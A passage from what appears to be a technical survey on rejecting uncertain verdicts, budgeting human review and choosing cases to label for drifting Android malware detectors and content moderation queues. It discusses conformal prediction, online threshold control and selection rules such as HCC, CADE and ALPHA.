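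Step 3 relies on exchangeability. If a new malicious app is exchangeable with the 99 malicious apps in the calibration set, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the probability that its p-value for malware is 4% or less is at most 4%. A threshold of 4% will therefore withhold correct verdicts on no more than 4% of malware, on average over possible calibration sets. The threshold limits unnecessary rejections but not missed malware, because the system compares a malicious app misclassified as benign with benign calibration apps, and no theorem guarantees that it will look unusual among them.

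Step 4 relies on a similar assumption, since thresholds that gave the best F1 on the calibration set will do well later only if later malware and benign apps resemble those in that set. When they do not, new apps often have low p-values and the system rejects more of them than planned, as Barbero and colleagues observed under drift. This is partly desirable in a system meant to detect drift, because many low p-values are evidence that exchangeability has failed. But when new malware resembles benign software, it has high credibility as a benign app, and the system misclassifies it without warning.

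If nonconformity is computed from the decision score, the inductive evaluator also preserves most of the original ranking. A higher score always means equal or higher credibility among apps the classifier labels malicious, as does a lower score among those it labels benign. Apart from creating ties, converting scores to p-values changes only how the two groups interleave, much like recalibrating each class separately.

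### Sixteen confidence scores on Android apps

Herzog and colleagues tested conformal rejection and simpler scores with AURORA, a framework that evaluates confidence and workload as well as detection. The results here are from the October 2026 version of their study, whose tables differ from those in earlier versions. They used the extended Hypercube dataset, which leaves out apps that exactly one antivirus product detects. They trained the detectors on 67,953 labelled apps from 2021 and ran them on 157,012 apps from 2022 to 2024 in monthly batches. They used the first six months only to set the initial rejection threshold, which left 30 months for testing.

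At the start of each month, the protocol sets the threshold, without using labels, at the level that would have led the detector to withhold an average of 400 verdicts a month over the preceding six months. The detector then withholds its verdict on every app in the new month whose uncertainty exceeds the threshold. At the end of the month, it receives labels for exactly 400 apps, chosen by uncertainty, and is updated. The withheld apps and the labelled apps need not be the same, and withholding a verdict has no effect on training.

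The study covers ten classifiers. Besides Drebin and DeepDrebin, they include a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and SecSVM, a linear classifier that limits the weight of any single feature. DRMD uses reinforcement learning, RAMDA compresses each app into a short code before classifying it, and TIF is designed to learn patterns that hold across months. MalCertain overturns some of its benign verdicts when uncertainty measures suggest malware. HCC and CADE learn how similar apps are, and each is tested twice, once with its own uncertainty score and once with the ordinary probability that the network assigns to its verdict. Applying Transcendent's two evaluators to both Drebin and DeepDrebin adds four more configurations, for a total of sixteen.

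Values in the table are averages over the 30 months and five training runs, except the trend, which is the median slope between pairs of months, averaged over the runs. The rejection column shows the change in F1, in points, when the detector withheld its uncertain verdicts and the evaluators scored only the rest.

| Configuration | F1 (%) | Excess area × 100 | Errors among 400 most uncertain | Change in F1 from rejection | Share referred | F1 trend per month |
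|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 38.5 | 4.53 | 30.3% | −7.4 | 9.9% | −1.23 |
| CADE, own score | 38.3 | 8.20 | 18.0% | +4.2 | 12.7% | −0.81 |
| CADE, probability | 38.3 | 7.04 | 21.4% | −35.5 | 23.6% | −0.81 |
| HCC, own score | 39.1 | 7.12 | 17.2% | +4.1 | 16.2% | −1.04 |
| HCC, probability | 39.1 | 5.36 | 27.4% | −13.3 | 10.2% | −1.04 |
| Drebin | 30.4 | 5.18 | 29.7% | −7.3 | 10.1% | −1.32 |
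| Random forest | 37.8 | 4.99 | 29.6% | −13.0 | 10.9% | −0.82 |
| SecSVM | 26.8 | 5.61 | 27.4% | −4.3 | 9.6% | −1.61 |
| DRMD | 43.5 | 5.41 | 30.6% | +0.1 | 10.3% | −0.93 |
| RAMDA | 41.5 | 6.15 | 30.1% | −7.3 | 11.2% | −0.89 |
| TIF | 38.3 | 5.68 | 27.5% | −18.1 | 8.9% | −1.20 |
| MalCertain | 29.7 | 6.35 | 28.4% | −5.0 | 9.1% | −1.33 |
| Conformal Drebin, one fold | 31.5 | 5.24 | 27.2% | +6.0 | 9.9% | −1.34 |
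| Conformal Drebin, five folds | 32.2 | 5.17 | 27.2% | +6.1 | 9.9% | −1.33 |
| Conformal DeepDrebin, one fold | 37.7 | 4.87 | 25.3% | +6.4 | 11.2% | −1.23 |
| Conformal DeepDrebin, five folds | 38.4 | 4.70 | 26.7% | +7.0 | 11.4% | −1.33 |

The 400 most uncertain apps contained between 17% and 31% of a month's errors, compared with 11.7% for 400 apps chosen at random. In a month with 3,400 apps and the study's typical error rate of 8.1%, the detector makes about 275 errors. Even with the best score, only about 84 of these are among the 400 apps reviewed, so reviewers confirm a correct verdict four times in five and 190 errors remain.

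Each review was more useful when the budget was smaller. RAMDA's 50 most uncertain apps contained 7.2% of the month's errors, nearly five times the share expected by chance, while DRMD, which led at a budget of 400, found only 2.6 times the share expected by chance. The top of the ranking is therefore the most informative part. The runs with smaller budgets came from a separate set of experiments, so the comparison is approximate.

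DRMD had the highest F1, but DeepDrebin, a fairly simple network, ranked its verdicts best, with the lowest excess area (4.53). That excess means its selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 4.5 percentage points higher than a perfect ordering of the same verdicts would give.

### Errors at the top of the ranking

The risk-coverage curves show how many errors remain among the verdicts a detector keeps, even when it rejects most cases. DeepDrebin was wrong on 4.6% of the most confident half of its verdicts and 3.9% of the most confident quarter. Rejecting three-quarters of all apps would therefore only about halve the typical error rate of 8.1%.

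Some detectors were most often wrong when they were most confident. With CADE's own score, the most confident 1% of verdicts had an error rate of 16.8%, twice the typical overall rate, and selective risk stayed above that rate until coverage reached about 35%. This score measures how far an app lies from the centre of the nearest known group, on the assumption that errors lie far from the centre. An earlier version of the study found that CADE's errors often lay close to the centres. DRMD's most confident 1% of verdicts had an error rate of 13.0%, compared with 5.5% for its most confident 10%. A system that referred only uncertain cases would not send these confident errors for review.

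### Why rejecting uncertain verdicts can lower F1

For nine of the sixteen configurations, rejection lowered the F1 of the verdicts that remained. This seems odd, since all sixteen scores placed more errors among the uncertain apps than chance would. The reason is that F1 does not count all right verdicts equally. In terms of malware caught (TP), false alarms (FP) and malware missed (FN),

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

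F1 rises when the detector withholds an error, falls when it withholds a correct malware verdict and stays the same when it withholds a correct benign verdict. If many of its correct malware verdicts have low confidence, withholding uncertain predictions removes them along with the errors.

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 apps, 100 are malicious. One score selects the 100 apps nearest the decision boundary for review, and the other selects only apps that the detector labelled benign.

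| | No referrals | 100 nearest the boundary | 100 labelled benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware caught automatically | 40 | 15 | 40 |
| False alarms | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Malware missed | 60 | 45 | 48 |
| Errors among the referrals | – | 25 | 12 |
| Error rate of accepted verdicts | 8.0% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| F1 of accepted verdicts | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| F1 after correct reviews | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

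Referring apps near the boundary finds twice as many errors and gives a better result after review. But the F1 of the accepted verdicts falls sharply, because 25 apps that the detector had correctly flagged go to reviewers instead. An operator who looked only at that F1 would choose the worse method of selecting apps for review.

The two HCC configurations follow this pattern. They make identical predictions and learn from the same labels, but 27.4% of errors fall among the 400 apps ranked most uncertain by the probability score, compared with 17.2% for HCC's own score. Rejection based on the probability score lowers F1 by 13.3 points, while rejection based on HCC's own score raises it by 4.1. Part of the difference arises because using HCC's own score means referring more apps, 16.2% instead of 10.2%.

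The gains of 6 to 7 points for the conformal configurations probably have a similar cause. The system compares a flagged app with the malware in the calibration set, including malware that the classifier missed. If the classifier missed 30% of that malware, even an app just over the boundary fits the malware class at least as well as the missed 30%, so its credibility cannot be much below 30%. A low threshold would never withhold a malware verdict. Benign verdicts have almost no such floor, because the classifier mislabels few benign calibration apps. Most rejections would therefore fall on apps labelled benign, which raises accepted-set F1 without improving the error ranking. In the table, the conformal versions of Drebin and DeepDrebin place slightly fewer errors among their 400 most uncertain apps than the originals. The comparison is not exact, because the conformal and original versions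 also learned from different labels.

Whether a fall in accepted-set F1 matters depends on what happens to the withheld apps. If they stay in quarantine without review, correct detections among them still protect users, but benign apps stay blocked too. If reviewers label them promptly, accepted-set F1 is a poor measure of how well the whole system works. Herzog and colleagues caution that it does not estimate detection after review. CADE's probability score, which lost 35.5 points, had separate problems. Tied scores and a badly fitting threshold led it to refer almost a quarter of all apps, and in about a fifth of its monthly results it accepted fewer than 20 apps, too few for the study to compute F1.

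### How ranking and workload changed over the test months

F1 fell in every configuration, by 0.8 to 1.6 points a month, and in all 80 runs. Labelling 400 apps a month, 7% to 24% of arrivals, did not stop the decline. The confidence ranking usually got worse too. Herzog and colleagues measured how often a wrong verdict received higher uncertainty than a right one from the same month, where 50% is no better than chance. Between the first six test months and the last six, this fell from 72% to 65% for DeepDrebin and from 62% to 48% for HCC's own score. Only three configurations avoided a decline, and one of these, CADE with the probability score, started at 54%.

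Conformal rejection did not slow the deterioration. The five-fold version of DeepDrebin fell from 71% to 61%, a steeper drop than the original's, and its F1 also declined slightly faster. Part of the reason may be that the calibration data include apps the system selected for labelling because their credibility was low. The data are therefore not a representative sample of any month, and the exchangeability that the p-values require would fail even without drift.

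The number of referrals also departed from the quota even though the protocol reset the threshold each month, so controlling workload needs methods designed for that purpose. On average, thirteen configurations referred fewer apps than the quota allowed, and the other three referred more. The shortfall widened over time for twelve of the thirteen. Changes in the scores were not the only cause. Monthly arrivals fell from about 5,600 apps to 1,700, and a threshold set on busy months produces fewer referrals in a quiet month even if the apps look the same. For the median configuration, the monthly count typically missed the target of 400 by 148, compared with 257 when the threshold stayed at its level from the first half of 2022. With that fixed threshold, HCC's own score produced 1,159 referrals a month, almost three times the quota.

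### Older datasets and the limits of the study

The decline in F1 is largely absent on older data. Herzog and colleagues ran Drebin, DeepDrebin, HCC, CADE and Transcendent on AndroZoo, APIGraph and the Transcendent dataset, and no configuration lost F1 faster than 0.7 points a month. Rejection also worked better on these datasets. DeepDrebin lost 7.4 points from rejection on Hypercube but gained on all three older datasets at every budget.

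However, stable detection did not always come with a stable ranking of errors. On AndroZoo with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month while its ability to rank errors fell from 76% to 46%. An operator who tracked only F1 would not have noticed the referrals becoming useless. With 400 labels a month, HCC had the highest F1 on AndroZoo, but its F1 fell by more than 30 points when it rejected its uncertain verdicts. The Hypercube experiments used different training procedures, so the datasets alone may not explain the difference in results.

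The study is the broadest comparison of rejection methods for Android malware covered here, but it favours the detectors by assuming that every label arrives at the end of the month and is correct. In practice, antivirus labels can change later. All the detectors use Drebin's features, and Herzog and colleagues do not know whether the results extend to other features or other kinds of threat. The study tests adapted versions of HCC and CADE on Hypercube, so those results do not establish how well the original systems perform.

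The measures of error ranking also treat a missed malicious app and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, a score that finds a few missed apps may be more useful than one that finds many false alarms, and the order of the configurations could change. The experiments also did not include a comparison with labelling randomly chosen apps, which would have shown how much of the retraining benefit came from choosing uncertain ones.

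The experiment replays recorded apps, so no attacker responds to the detector. The malware's writers may have been trying to evade antivirus products at the time, but they could not probe these sixteen scores or learn which apps went to reviewers. Herzog and colleagues did not test robustness to deliberate evasion. An attacker who could see which predictions were accepted or rejected would have reason to look for the confident errors the detector already makes.

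## Keeping referrals within the reviewers' capacity

A threshold chosen from past scores fits the review budget only while new scores resemble the old ones. Suppose the service with 1,000,000 cases a day sets its threshold to refer 2,000, the most its team can label. If an attack triples the number of cases above the threshold, the system refers 6,000. To avoid this, the operator can rank each day's cases and refer the 2,000 most uncertain, or adjust the threshold as cases arrive.

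| Rule | When the system can refer a case | Referrals in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | On arrival | No limit |
| 2,000 top-ranked cases | After the day's last case | Exactly 2,000 |
| Threshold adjusted online | On arrival | Can exceed 2,000, by a limited number |

Ranking meets the budget exactly, but it can't start until the whole batch has arrived. If cases arrive evenly, those in a daily batch wait 12 hours on average before the system decides whether to refer them. Hourly batches cut this to 30 minutes, but every hour then gets about 83 reviews, whether or not it contains an attack. A fixed threshold with a hard stop after 2,000 referrals acts at once and stays within the budget. But on the day with 6,000 candidates, it would use up the budget by 8 a.m., and later cases would get no review, however uncertain they were.

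### Adjusting the threshold after each case

Let u_t be the uncertainty score of case t, between 0 and 1, and let q_t be the current threshold. The system refers the case if u_t > q_t. Write R_t = 1 for a referral and R_t = 0 otherwise. For a target share of referrals ρ and a step size η, the update is

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(R_t − ρ).

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, use this update to control how often a forecast is wrong. Their score measures the size of the forecast's error, and the update counts how often that score exceeds the threshold. If the score measures uncertainty instead, the same update controls how often cases are referred.

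In the example below, the target is 20% and the step size is 0.1, so the threshold rises by 0.08 after a referral and falls by 0.02 after any other case. The scores drift upwards from the fourth case.

| Case | Uncertainty | Threshold | Referred? | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.78 | No | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.76 | No | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.74 | Yes | 0.82 |
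| 5 | 0.85 | 0.82 | Yes | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.90 | No | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.88 | No | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.86 | Yes | 0.94 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.94 | No | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 | No | 0.90 |

A threshold fixed at 0.70 would have referred eight of the ten cases. The adjusted threshold referred four, still twice the target. Ranking the whole batch would have referred exactly two, cases 8 and 10. The online rule referred case 1 but did not refer case 10, the most uncertain of all, because it processed each case without information about later ones.

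### Why the referral rate holds for any sequence of scores

After T cases, the threshold has moved by η times the surplus of referrals over the target:

q_{T+1} − q_1 = η × (number of referrals − ρT).

In the table, the threshold rose by 0.20, which is 0.1 times the surplus of two referrals. A large surplus would therefore require a large rise in the threshold, and this cannot happen. Once the threshold is above 1, no score can exceed it, so the system refers nothing and the threshold falls. Once it is below 0, the system refers every case and the threshold rises. It can overshoot either end by at most one step. If it starts between 0 and 1, the share of cases referred therefore differs from ρ by at most

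(1 + η) / (ηT).

With a step size of 0.1, this bound is 11/T, which is too loose to be useful after ten cases but guarantees a rate within one percentage point of the target after 1,100. The proof involves no probabilities and holds for any sequence of bounded scores, even if an attacker picks each score after seeing the threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes the bound as an envelope that narrows over time and forces the average back whenever it strays outside.

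The guarantee covers only the number of cases the system refers, not which cases it chooses. Suppose the target is 0.2% and the step size is 1,000. One referral raises the threshold far above 1, and it takes 499 more cases to come back down. The system then refers the next case whatever its score, so it meets the target exactly but selects no better than if it picked every 500th case.

Smaller steps let the threshold settle near the level that separates the most uncertain cases from the rest, but they allow a larger surplus. The surplus is at most 11 referrals with a step size of 0.1 and 1,001 with a step size of 0.001. Small steps also react slowly when the scores change. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set the step size to a tenth of the highest recent score. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) describes the same trade-off for forecasts, where aggressive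 settings oscillate after a sudden change and cautious ones lag behind it. It proposes combining several controllers instead of choosing one.

The full method of Angelopoulos and colleagues adds a correction for accumulated error and a forecast of the coming scores. The forecast could raise the referral threshold before a regular Monday rush. They tested the method on forecasts of Covid-19 deaths in California, using intervals that should contain the true number 80% of the time. Over ten weeks in the winter of 2020–21, the official forecast's intervals contained the true number in two weeks and the corrected intervals in seven. Seven in ten is still below the target because the guarantee applies to the long-run average, so coverage can be lower in any particular ten weeks.

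### From a share of cases to a number of reviews

The update above controls the percentage of cases referred, but reviewers only have time for a certain number. If arrivals double, so do referrals. This matters in practice because monthly arrivals in Herzog and colleagues' Android test fell by about 70%.

A small change fixes this. The threshold still rises by η after each referral, but it now falls by η at regular intervals, once for each case the reviewers have time for, and stops at 0. For 2,000 reviews a day, the interval is 43 seconds. A referral can happen only while the threshold is below 1, so referrals over any period exceed the reviewers' capacity by less than 1/η + 1. With a step size of 0.01, the system refers at most 2,100 cases in any 24 hours, even if an attack multiplies the arrivals by a hundred.

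If reviewers work at a steady pace, this threshold equals η times the number of cases waiting, because each referral adds a case to the queue and each completed review removes one. With 50 cases waiting, the threshold is 0.5, and with 100 the system refers nothing more. An operator could therefore set the threshold by counting the waiting cases, which would also account for reviewers who are ill or slower than usual.

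### Controlling errors requires labels

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, apply a similar update to an error rate. Their method gives each case a set of plausible labels. For a detector, the set can contain "harmful", "benign", both or neither, and a system could accept the verdict when there is exactly one label and refer the case otherwise. An error, err_t = 1, occurs when the set lacks the true label. For a target error rate α and a step size γ, the method updates a working level α_t:

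α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

An error lowers α_t and makes later sets larger. A set that contains the true label raises α_t slightly. For any sequence of cases, the share of errors after T cases is within (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT) of the target. With the paper's step size γ of 0.005 and a target of 10%, this bound is 181/T, or 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 cases.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on daily stock volatility, with intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Over two-year windows, the percentage of intervals that did so differed from 90% by about as much as chance alone would produce. With a fixed α, the percentage was sometimes far from 90%, for example for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. They plotted four of the twelve stocks, chosen because the fixed version clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did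 well on all twelve.

A stock's volatility is known at the end of each day, so the method's errors can always be measured, whereas a detector's errors can be measured only on cases that somebody labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that adaptive conformal inference is a special case of their update, so the same mathematics applies to controlling errors and controlling referrals. But referrals can be counted immediately, while errors among accepted verdicts may never be discovered. Newer methods, such as the algorithms in *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), also require the true outcome before each update.

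An operator could update α_t using only the reviewed cases, but this would control the sets' error rate only among those cases. Malware that the detector confidently accepts as benign would never be counted. Suppose the detector receives identical data on two days and the reviewers return identical labels, but on the second day 150 of the accepted cases are harmful instead of benign. Any rule that uses only the scores and the reviewers' labels will do the same thing on both days. Unless something links the accepted cases to labelled ones, the operator can therefore guarantee the workload but not the accuracy of the accepted verdicts. Stationarity provides such a link by letting old labels stand in for the missing new ones.

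Even with a label for every case, one threshold could not control both the error rate and the number of referrals. If errors keep occurring, α_t can fall below 0, and then every prediction set contains both labels and the system refers every case. The operator might set a floor on α_t to limit referrals, but *When World Models Lie* (2026) states the error guarantee only for an update without such limits.

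### Reviewers as a queue

A harmful post left online while it awaits review continues to do harm, and the number of referrals does not by itself determine how long they wait. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, include this waiting time in a model of a social platform. They cite Facebook's 2023 figures of about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer.

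In their model, at most one post arrives in each period. The algorithm sees only its type, such as text or video, and makes three decisions:

- **Classification:** it keeps or removes the post at once, subject to later correction by a reviewer.
- **Admission:** it decides whether the post joins the review queue.
- **Scheduling:** it chooses which waiting post the reviewers examine next.

A post has a harm value in every period of its lifetime, positive if the post is harmful and negative if it is benign. Keeping a harmful post or removing a benign one incurs a loss equal to the size of that value. Posts of the same type vary, so even the best verdict for the type is sometimes wrong. A post incurs the expected loss of that verdict in every period until someone reviews it or its lifetime ends. But admitting a post for review also lengthens the wait for others.

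Their simplest example shows why a fixed threshold fails. One post arrives every period, and reviewers finish a review in half of all periods. All posts are of the same type and have the same score, so a fixed threshold must admit all of them or none. If it admits none, no errors are corrected. If it admits all of them, the queue grows by one post every two periods, and eventually every post reaches the end of its lifetime before its review. Admitting half the posts would be far better.

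Lykouris and Weng instead compare the value of a review with the length of the queue. Their algorithm, BACID, admits a post if

β × (expected loss per period) × (lifetime) ≥ number of posts of that type already waiting,

where β = 1/√(K × longest lifetime) and K is the number of types. It then reviews the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed, oldest post first. This resembles the clock-driven threshold above, since a longer queue raises the bar for the next post. In the terms of Chow's rule, the queue length sets the price of a review.

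Suppose that in the one-type example posts last 10,000 periods and the best automatic verdict loses 0.5 per period. Then β is 0.01, and BACID admits a post whenever 50 or fewer are waiting. BACID admits about half of all posts. Each admitted post waits about 100 periods and loses about 50, compared with 5,000 for a post that nobody reviews.

### What the regret bound promises

Lykouris and Weng measure regret, the average loss per period in excess of an idealised benchmark's. The benchmark uses advance knowledge of the arrival rates and the reviewers' capacity, and every post it admits gets an immediate review. It must keep admissions within capacity over windows of at most w periods. In the example, the benchmark, like BACID, admits half the posts, so BACID's regret is the average loss from waiting, about 25 per period. Admitting no posts gives a regret of 2,500.

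In general, BACID's regret is at most of the order of w√(Kℓ) + K, where ℓ is the longest lifetime. If lifetimes become 100 times as long, the main term grows tenfold, whereas the regret of a fixed threshold can grow a hundredfold. Lykouris and Weng also construct a case in which every deterministic stationary policy has a regret of at least √ℓ/6, so no policy of this kind can achieve a better rate in ℓ than the square root.

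Arrivals and capacity can change over time without invalidating the bound. In one simulation of 500,000 periods, staffing alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for the next 1,000. BACID's regret stayed close to zero. A policy that knew the arrival rates and capacity in every period but ignored the queue did much worse.

### Admitting cases for their labels

BACID requires the distribution of costs for each type of post. When these distributions must be learned from reviews, a common approach is optimism, which means assuming that a review has the highest value consistent with the data so far and admitting posts accordingly. This is intended to direct reviews to uncertain types until the uncertainty is gone.

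Lykouris and Weng show how this can fail. In their example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but text stays online 96 times as long. Reviewing text is therefore worth more, even on the most optimistic assumption about videos. A long queue of text builds up before the first video arrives, and the scheduler always takes the longer queue. With high probability, reviewers never see a video, so the algorithm has no data on videos and keeps all of them online.

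The optimistic rule counts only the value of correcting the post under review, but labelling one video would also improve the verdict on every later video. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a second queue for posts whose main value is their label. The queue holds one post at a time, which reviewers take first. A post enters if the queue is empty and the data do not yet show clearly whether its type is harmful on average. Over T periods, the number of such posts grows only with the logarithm of T, so learning takes a shrinking share of the reviewers' time. This learning adds a term of the order of Kℓ/√T to the regret, and others that shrink faster. Another version shares information between similar types, so its worst-case bound does not depend on K.

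These results assume that reviewers are always right, that the platform knows how long posts will last, and that the cost distribution of each type never changes. The last assumption rules out drift within a type. Suppose the algorithm has learned that a type is mostly benign and attackers then start using it. The second queue will admit few further posts of that type, because the type's average cost seems settled. The ordinary queue may not help either, since a type with a short queue can go without reviews for a long time, as the videos did. Lykouris and Weng name changing cost distributions as an open problem.

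### Delay near full capacity

Even when referrals stay within capacity on average, they can wait a long time. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook used to plan its review teams. It replays past cases along with reviewers' schedules and skills, so planners can see the effect of a new arrangement before adopting it. In one example, they considered giving reviewers in Texas another queue.

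| | Current arrangement | With the additional queue |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer hours available | 1,660 | 1,660 |
| Hours of work | 1,601 | 1,653 |
| Utilisation | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| Average time to a decision | 189 seconds | 1,343 seconds |

The work increased by 3%, but the delay became seven times as long. At 96.4% utilisation, the share of available time spent on cases, reviewers had 59 hours to spare for catching up after a busy spell. The change left only seven. These simulated figures are a poor guide to waiting times on platforms today, but delays generally rise steeply near full capacity when cases arrive irregularly. An online threshold should therefore aim below the reviewers' maximum. If the team can do at most 2,000 reviews a day without a pause, a target of 1,900 would leave 5% of their time for catching up.

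To order urgent reports for review, Makhijani and colleagues tested a priority score that added the predicted probability of escalation to a term that grew with time in the queue. When waiting time had more weight, fewer cases exceeded the agreed time limit, but the cases that escalated waited longer.

Makhijani and colleagues compared two ways of sharing reviewers among three groups of queues. Strict ranking always took the most important group first, while the other method reserved 40% of assignments for the group with fewer high-value cases. They measured the value of a review by the harm it prevents relative to the effort it takes. By this measure, strict ranking did better when reviewers were scarce, and the reserved share did better once capacity grew. Strict ranking can also leave a low-priority queue with no reviews, which is why the videos in Lykouris and Weng's example had no labels.

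## Choosing cases to label and retraining on them

How much a detector gains from retraining depends on which cases reviewers label. In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) gave an XGBoost detector 50 labels a month on Android apps from July 2020 to December 2021. Its average F1 was 0.63 when they picked the 50 apps at random and 0.81 when they picked the apps the detector was least sure about.

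A selection rule gives every new case a score, and reviewers label the cases with the highest scores. The rules differ in what they measure, so each misses a different kind of drift.

### Cases near the decision boundary

Uncertainty sampling selects the cases on which the detector is closest to changing its verdict. If f(x) is the estimated probability that case x is harmful, its uncertainty is

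U(x) = 1 − max(f(x), 1 − f(x)).

This is 0.5 when both verdicts are equally probable and 0 when the detector is certain. With two classes, versions based on margin or entropy rank cases in the same order, because each depends only on how far f(x) is from 50%. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, tested three such versions with a random forest and got recalls of 72.5%, 72.3% and 69.5% in one setting. Only ties and randomness in training can explain that gap, so differences of two or three points between other rules in the study may not mean much either.

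Uncertainty sampling works well when a known type of malware drifts gradually towards the decision boundary, but it misses malware that the detector confidently labels benign. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) reports an example from June 2014, when F1 fell to 0.79 for a linear classifier with uncertainty sampling and to 0.83 for the paper's own detector, HCC. (This Chen is not the first author of *Is It Overkill?*.) Both detectors missed every app from Mecor, a ransomware family that made up almost half of the missed malware. Uncertainty sampling selected no Mecor apps for labelling, and the linear classifier's F1 stayed low for the rest of the year. HCC's rule selected some that month, and its F1 was back at 0.94 by July.

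### Distance from known families

CADE, one of the detectors in Herzog and colleagues' comparison, looks for unfamiliar apps instead of uncertain verdicts. It trains an encoder, a neural network that turns each app into a point, so that apps from the same malware family lie close together and far from other families. Benign apps count as one more family. A new app's score is its normalised distance from the nearest known family.

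Reviewing the apps with the highest distance scores suits malware that resembles nothing in the training data. But an encoder trained mostly on benign apps often places new malware among them and so gives it a low score. Chen and colleagues trained such an encoder on benign apps and two malware families, then tested it on apps from a third family. About half of these landed in or near the benign region. The rule can also use up reviews on harmless apps that are merely unusual.

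In their tests on the APIGraph dataset, with 200 labels a month, a linear classifier missed 21.7% of malware when CADE's rule chose the apps to label and 14.1% when uncertainty sampling chose them. A rebuilt version of CADE missed 11.8%, using a neural network that classified the encoded apps and started each update from its old weights. Much of the original version's higher miss rate therefore came from something other than its selection rule.

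### Disagreement with the nearest labelled apps

HCC changes the encoder so that new malware is more likely to land near other malware. For a chosen distance m, training pushes apps towards these positions:

- Two benign apps, or two malicious apps from different families, should be at most m apart.
- Two malicious apps from the same family should be as close as possible.
- A benign app and a malicious app should be at least 2m apart.

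To score a new app, HCC treats its own verdict as the true label and measures how badly the app would then violate these requirements. It compares the app with its nearest neighbours in the labelled data, at distances d, and adds a term for the classifier's uncertainty. The result is the pseudo-loss:

L(x) = average of max(0, d − m) over neighbours with the same label
 + average of max(0, 2m − d) over neighbours with the other label
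 − λ log max(f(x), 1 − f(x)).

The same-family requirement does not apply because the verdict does not include a family. But reviewers must name one, so each label takes more work than a verdict of harmful or benign.

In the invented example below, the detector labels four apps benign, and reviewers have time to review only one. Both m and λ are 1, and for simplicity all the rules use the same encoder.

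| App | Confidence | Distance from nearest family centre | Nearest labelled apps | Uncertainty | Pseudo-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 1.0 | Benign, at 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| B | 90% | 1.2 | Benign at 0.8, malicious at 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.61 |
| C | 97% | 3.0 | Benign, at 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| D | 99% | 0.4 | Benign, at 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Uncertainty sampling selects A, and the distance rule selects C. The pseudo-loss selects B because a malicious app is 0.5 away from it, and that distance should be at least 2 if B is benign. The shortfall adds 1.5 to the loss, and the classifier's uncertainty adds 0.11. Mecor may have been a case like B. If D is malware that closely imitates benign software, none of the rules will select it.

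### How much the selection rule contributed to HCC

Chen and colleagues trained detectors on Android apps from 2012 and tested them on the APIGraph dataset up to 2018. A classifier they never updated missed 38% of malware on average. With 200 labels a month, about 5% of the apps, the best earlier method missed 14% and HCC missed 9%. They then tested the parts of HCC separately.

| Classifier | Selection rule | Malware missed | False positive rate |
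|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Uncertainty | 14.1% | 0.86% |
| HCC | Uncertainty | 11.9% | 0.45% |
| HCC | Credibility, from Transcendent | 12.3% | 0.53% |
| HCC without the family hierarchy | Pseudo-loss | 11.0% | 0.53% |
| HCC | Pseudo-loss | 9.4% | 0.48% |

The new classifier alone closed about half of the gap between 14.1% and 9.4%, and the selection rule closed the rest. Later studies found a smaller benefit from the rule. *ALPHA* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with HCC's encoder and 200 labels a month. The classifier missed 12.3% of malware with pseudo-loss selection and 12.7% with uncertainty sampling, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. Alam and colleagues removed duplicate apps from the data and found that XGBoost with plain uncertainty sampling beat HCC at 50 labels a month. On apps from 2019 to 2021, XGBoost had an F1 score of 0.81, compared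 with 0.69 for HCC.

The dataset also makes these methods look more effective than they are on newer apps. Han and colleagues measured drift in APIGraph and in a collection of AndroZoo apps from 2019 to 2021, and found about 2.4 times as much in the newer data. In Chen and colleagues' own test on that newer data, HCC still missed 28% of malware with 200 labels a month. The fall from 38% to 9% shows that updating matters, but it is a poor guide to what a detector could achieve today.

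### Unfamiliar inputs, unstable boundaries and changed densities

ALPHA, Han and colleagues' method, starts from a mathematical bound on error under drift. The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which studies the average error of many similar classifiers, such as slightly altered copies of a trained one. With high probability, their average error on new cases is at most

2η + D + 2β√e + R.

Here η is the share of new cases outside the range of the training data, and D is how often two randomly drawn classifiers disagree about a new case. β measures how much the density of cases has changed, e is how often two such classifiers both get a training case wrong, and R is a term that limits how far the classifiers move from where they started.

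If nothing has changed, β is 1. If two kinds of app each make up half of the training data but 80% and 20% of new cases, the first is now 1.6 times as common and the second 0.4 times as common, so β = √((1.6² + 0.4²)/2) = 1.17.

Minimising the whole bound at once would require balancing terms of very different sizes, so ALPHA handles η, D and β separately:

1. **Unfamiliar inputs:** It estimates how densely the training apps fill each region of the encoded data and flags new apps in nearly empty regions. It groups the flagged apps into clusters, and reviewers label one app from the middle of each.
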